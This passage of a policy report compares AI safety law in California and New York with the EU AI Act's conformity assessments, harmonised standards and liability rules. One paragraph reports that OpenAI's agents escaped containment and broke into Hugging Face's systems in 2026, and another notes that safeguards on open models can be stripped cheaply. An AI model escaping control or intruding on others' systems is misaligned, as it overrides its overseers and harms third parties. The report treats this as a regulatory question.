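In a letter to the Assembly's Speaker on 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) also found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill", despite welcoming the added flexibility. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download had a more specific reason to worry about reasonable care. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless, however good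 its safeguards were at release. Brookings also pointed out that a jury might reach the same conclusion under existing negligence law.

### The veto and the laws that followed

Governor Newsom's main complaint when he vetoed SB 1047 was that it selected models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. His veto was not based on the burden or standard of proof. In a passage quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He was asking legislators for better evidence about AI in general, not objecting to what developers would have to show about their own models.

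Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it, citing lessons from SB 1047. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and must report on each new model they release. The law does not require them to reach a particular level of safety, or even to take reasonable care. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish what the law requires, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, or departs from its own framework. The state then has to prove that what the company did doesn't match what it wrote, which is much easier than proving carelessness. But a developer with a weak framework can comply by following it. According to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators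 also excused false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

The same analysis describes how legislators narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. This mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener said that Newsom should have kept the original draft. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a covered model, acting on its own, had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. It is debatable whether this break-in did so, but OpenAI would at least have had to consider the question.

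In November, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) found that state law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. A newer statute, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of government-approved auditors. If someone sues an audited company over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. SB 1047 used almost the same wording for its four considerations. In September 2026, Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend whether to make independent verification mandatory. California's Attorney General and a state senator have since proposed a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

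New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the public cannot obtain the incident reports under the state's records law. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not qualify on that ground.

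The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For the developer that spent $200 million on computing power, New York's first fine would be at most a twentieth of SB 1047's. A new state office will receive the incident reports. It hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). In November, New York's Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the law.

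## How the EU makes providers show that high-risk systems comply

SB 1047 would have let a developer release a model before any official had read its statement of compliance. Most providers of high-risk systems under the AI Act will not need official approval either, but they will have to complete a conformity assessment before their first sale. Their burden of production then continues for years, and they must keep the evidence ready because Article 16 requires a provider to "demonstrate the conformity of the high-risk AI system" whenever a national authority makes a reasoned request.

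### The requirements and the evidence for them

Articles 8 to 15 contain the requirements. Under Article 8, providers must take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art. The other seven articles are more specific. For software that ranks job applicants, they would require roughly the following.

| Requirement | What the provider would have to show |
|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | It looked for foreseeable risks, such as unfair rejection of older applicants, and reduced them to an acceptable level |
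| Data (Article 10) | Its training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and it checked them for bias |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | It has an up-to-date file on the software's design, data and tests |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | The software automatically logs events that matter for tracing problems |
| Information for customers (Article 13) | The instructions give the software's accuracy and its known limits |
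| Human oversight (Article 14) | A recruiter can understand the rankings well enough to disregard them |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | The software performs consistently and resists errors and attacks |

The Act sets no minimum accuracy for such software and does not specify how convincing the evidence must be, so a provider and an authority could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is "acceptable".

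The technical documentation is the main evidence. The provider must write it before the sale, "in such a way as to demonstrate" compliance, and keep it for ten years. The European Union's Digital Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, use a simplified form that notified bodies must accept.

Article 17 also requires providers to have a quality management system, with written procedures for areas such as design, testing, data handling and incident reporting, and named people responsible for them. These procedures concern the company more than any one product. They help an authority judge whether a good test result came from a reliable process or from luck.

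### A hiring system goes through internal control

The provider of the hiring software would follow Annex VI, the procedure for internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17, then compares the technical documentation with the requirements. Finally, it checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation.

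If the software passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance. The provider then adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and kettles and can be digital for software. After registering itself and the software in an EU database, the provider can start selling.

The provider has to produce evidence, but nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the first employer uses the software. If the tests for bias are inconclusive, the provider itself decides at this stage whether they are good enough.

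### A biometric system usually needs a notified body

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance without their active involvement. Suppose a company sells software that identifies banned spectators in a stadium's camera footage, in a country where this is legal. Under Article 43(1), the company may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts). Otherwise, it must follow Annex VII and apply to a notified body.

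The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can inspect the training data where necessary, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. If the evidence does not show that the system complies, the notified body refuses the certificate and the provider cannot sell the system. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, after which the provider can apply for renewal.

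Because the two procedures differ, an inconclusive test can keep the stadium software off the market but need not delay the hiring software.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, will be responsible for outside assessments of the systems it supervises. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems in very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission must give this work to notified bodies, which the provider pays. Few systems will probably need these assessments, because biometrics is the only use in Annex III that can require an outside assessment, and the AI Office does not supervise most AI in regulated products.

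### Regulated products follow their own rules

AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the assessment that the product's own law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some product laws, including the one on toys, let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Article 43(3), as amended by the Digital Omnibus, clarifies that manufacturers do not lose this option merely because a product contains high-risk AI as a safety component.

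A manufacturer can choose to avoid outside assessment only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering *all* the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Until those exist, manufacturers appear unable to use this option, so the condition may matter more than the clarification.

When a product needs an outside assessment, notified bodies already authorised under product law can also check its AI, provided their authorisation covered certain criteria of independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Omnibus moved machinery out of this procedure, so the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

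### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Scheduled retraining of the hiring software would not count if the provider had determined the changes in advance and documented them, but adapting the software to recommend dismissals would count. The definition gives providers a reason to describe planned changes as broadly as an authority will accept.

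A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the burden of showing compliance. The customer may know little about how the original works, so the Omnibus specifies that the first provider must supply sufficient documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. A provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

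### How a harmonised standard shifts the burden

It is hard to prove that data is "sufficiently representative" or that accuracy is "appropriate" because people can reasonably disagree about what these terms mean. Harmonised standards are supposed to replace such terms with methods that an engineer can follow. The Commission requests a standard, and a European standards organisation writes it. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, as it explained in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions.

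Once that happens, Article 40 creates a presumption of conformity for systems that follow the standard. The European Commission's request for AI standards limits the presumption to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", and each cited standard will have an annex matching its clauses to the Act. A provider that follows a standard on data, for instance, would still have to show by other means that its human oversight was adequate.

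The presumption matters most when an authority investigates. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate whether it complies. The authority can demand the documentation and training data and, if these are not enough, the source code. If it finds a violation, it orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system, normally within 15 working days. A provider that breaches its duties can also be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

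Suppose the authority suspects that the hiring software disadvantages women. If no standard applies, it can ask the provider to demonstrate compliance and rely on gaps in the answer. If the provider followed a cited standard on bias testing, the authority needs its own evidence to overcome the presumption. It could show that the provider did not really follow the standard, that the standard does not cover this kind of bias, or that the standard is deficient, a ground Article 79 expressly recognises.

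Even if a system fully complies, Article 82 lets an authority order measures against it if the authority finds that it endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority must prove that risk. Under Article 83, however, the authority can restrict or ban a system without showing that it is dangerous if the provider lacks a declaration, CE marking or available technical documentation and does not correct this.

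### One standard out of many

Providers can hardly use the presumption yet. In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the standards to be finished. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and announced its publication in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Publication alone did not affect the burden of proof. The Official Journal has since cited the standard, which became applicable on 14 October according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards were still in development in October.

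EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, which is the subject of Article 17. The original wording of Article 40 grants a presumption of conformity only for the requirements on the system itself, but the Omnibus added a sentence implying that a presumption can cover Article 17 too, so authorities will probably accept one. That presumption would not establish that a particular hiring system is accurate or that its data are representative. The European Commission expects separate standards on risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company selling remote biometric identification can use internal control only once these standards are ready or the Commission has adopted common specifications instead.

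### Is self-assessment too weak?

A provider that assesses its own system loses sales if it finds a serious fault. Self-assessment therefore depends on a credible chance that someone will later catch a careless or dishonest provider. That chance may be small for hiring software, because a rejected applicant sees only the rejection, and bias against a group shows only when someone compares many decisions. Some member states have been slow to designate authorities that could make this comparison. When the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk, Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that several member states had not yet designated enforcement bodies.

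In the preamble to the original Act, legislators defended self-assessment as a starting point. They reasoned that certifiers had experience of product safety but that the systems in Annex III pose different risks, so they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

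This is a good reason not to send every hiring system to a notified body in 2027, since an inexperienced assessor could cause delay without finding many problems, but it does not show that providers will assess themselves honestly. The Commission will struggle to learn whether internal control works unless national authorities inspect a fair number of systems that nobody has complained about.

Harmonised standards raise a related problem, because whoever writes them largely decides how much evidence is enough. A standard that accepted a weak test for bias would help every provider that used it. The European Ombudsman's inquiry asked the Commission about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process, and the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on 27 November. Outsiders have had some influence, however. ANEC, which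 represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the start and pressed for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability.

### Are the requirements too demanding?

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required data sets to be "free of errors and complete". Hardly any large collection of real data meets that standard, so legislators changed the final text to require this only "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose. A provider can therefore comply with imperfect data if it can justify its efforts.

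Estimates of the cost of compliance vary widely. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5 to 9 percent of the system's value in total. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills 2026) attributes a much higher estimate to the Commission, €23,850 to €40,400 each for certain high-risk systems. The article is a weak basis for a firm conclusion, but even its upper figure would be modest for software with hundreds of customers, though it could determine whether a start-up with one or two customers finds its product worth selling.

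EU legislators blamed the burden on delays in standards and authorities, not on the requirements themselves. This is plausible, because a company that does not know which bias test an authority will accept may pay for several, or for lawyers to argue about one. Good standards should therefore reduce the cost without lowering protection, although careful testing will still cost money.

### Was the postponement necessary?

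The Digital Omnibus was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. It postponed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of standards and other support. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so providers will have to show compliance from those dates even if the remaining standards are late again.

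The case for delay is strongest for systems that need outside assessment. A provider cannot obtain a certificate if no notified body has the authority to issue one, so enforcing the rules anyway would have kept even safe systems off the market. The case is weaker for hiring software and the other systems that go through internal control. Their providers can assess compliance without a harmonised standard, though this costs more and the result is less certain.

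People affected by these systems lose more than 16 months of protection because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules start. The Omnibus clarifies that one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A provider that first sells its hiring software on 1 December 2027 could keep selling it without a conformity assessment as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Frequent updates will end the exemption for many products, but the exemption also gives providers a reason to put off improvements that might count as significant. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

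### Help for injured claimants

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, governs compensation, which these procedures do not provide. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness.

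Article 9 lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances caused the damage.

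If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, a causal link, or both once the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, which address the obstacles that Cen and colleagues found in lawsuits over proprietary software.

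The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and lost or corrupted data. It does not cover discrimination alone, so a job applicant rejected by biased software would have to use EU equality law, which requires an employer to disprove discrimination once the applicant has established facts that suggest it.

A breach of the AI Act's requirements could help a claimant with a physical injury prove that a product was defective, but only once those requirements apply. A patient injured by a newly marketed AI-guided medical device could rely on a breach of the existing medical device rules from 9 December 2026, but could not rely on a breach of the AI Act's own requirements for such devices until 2 August 2028.
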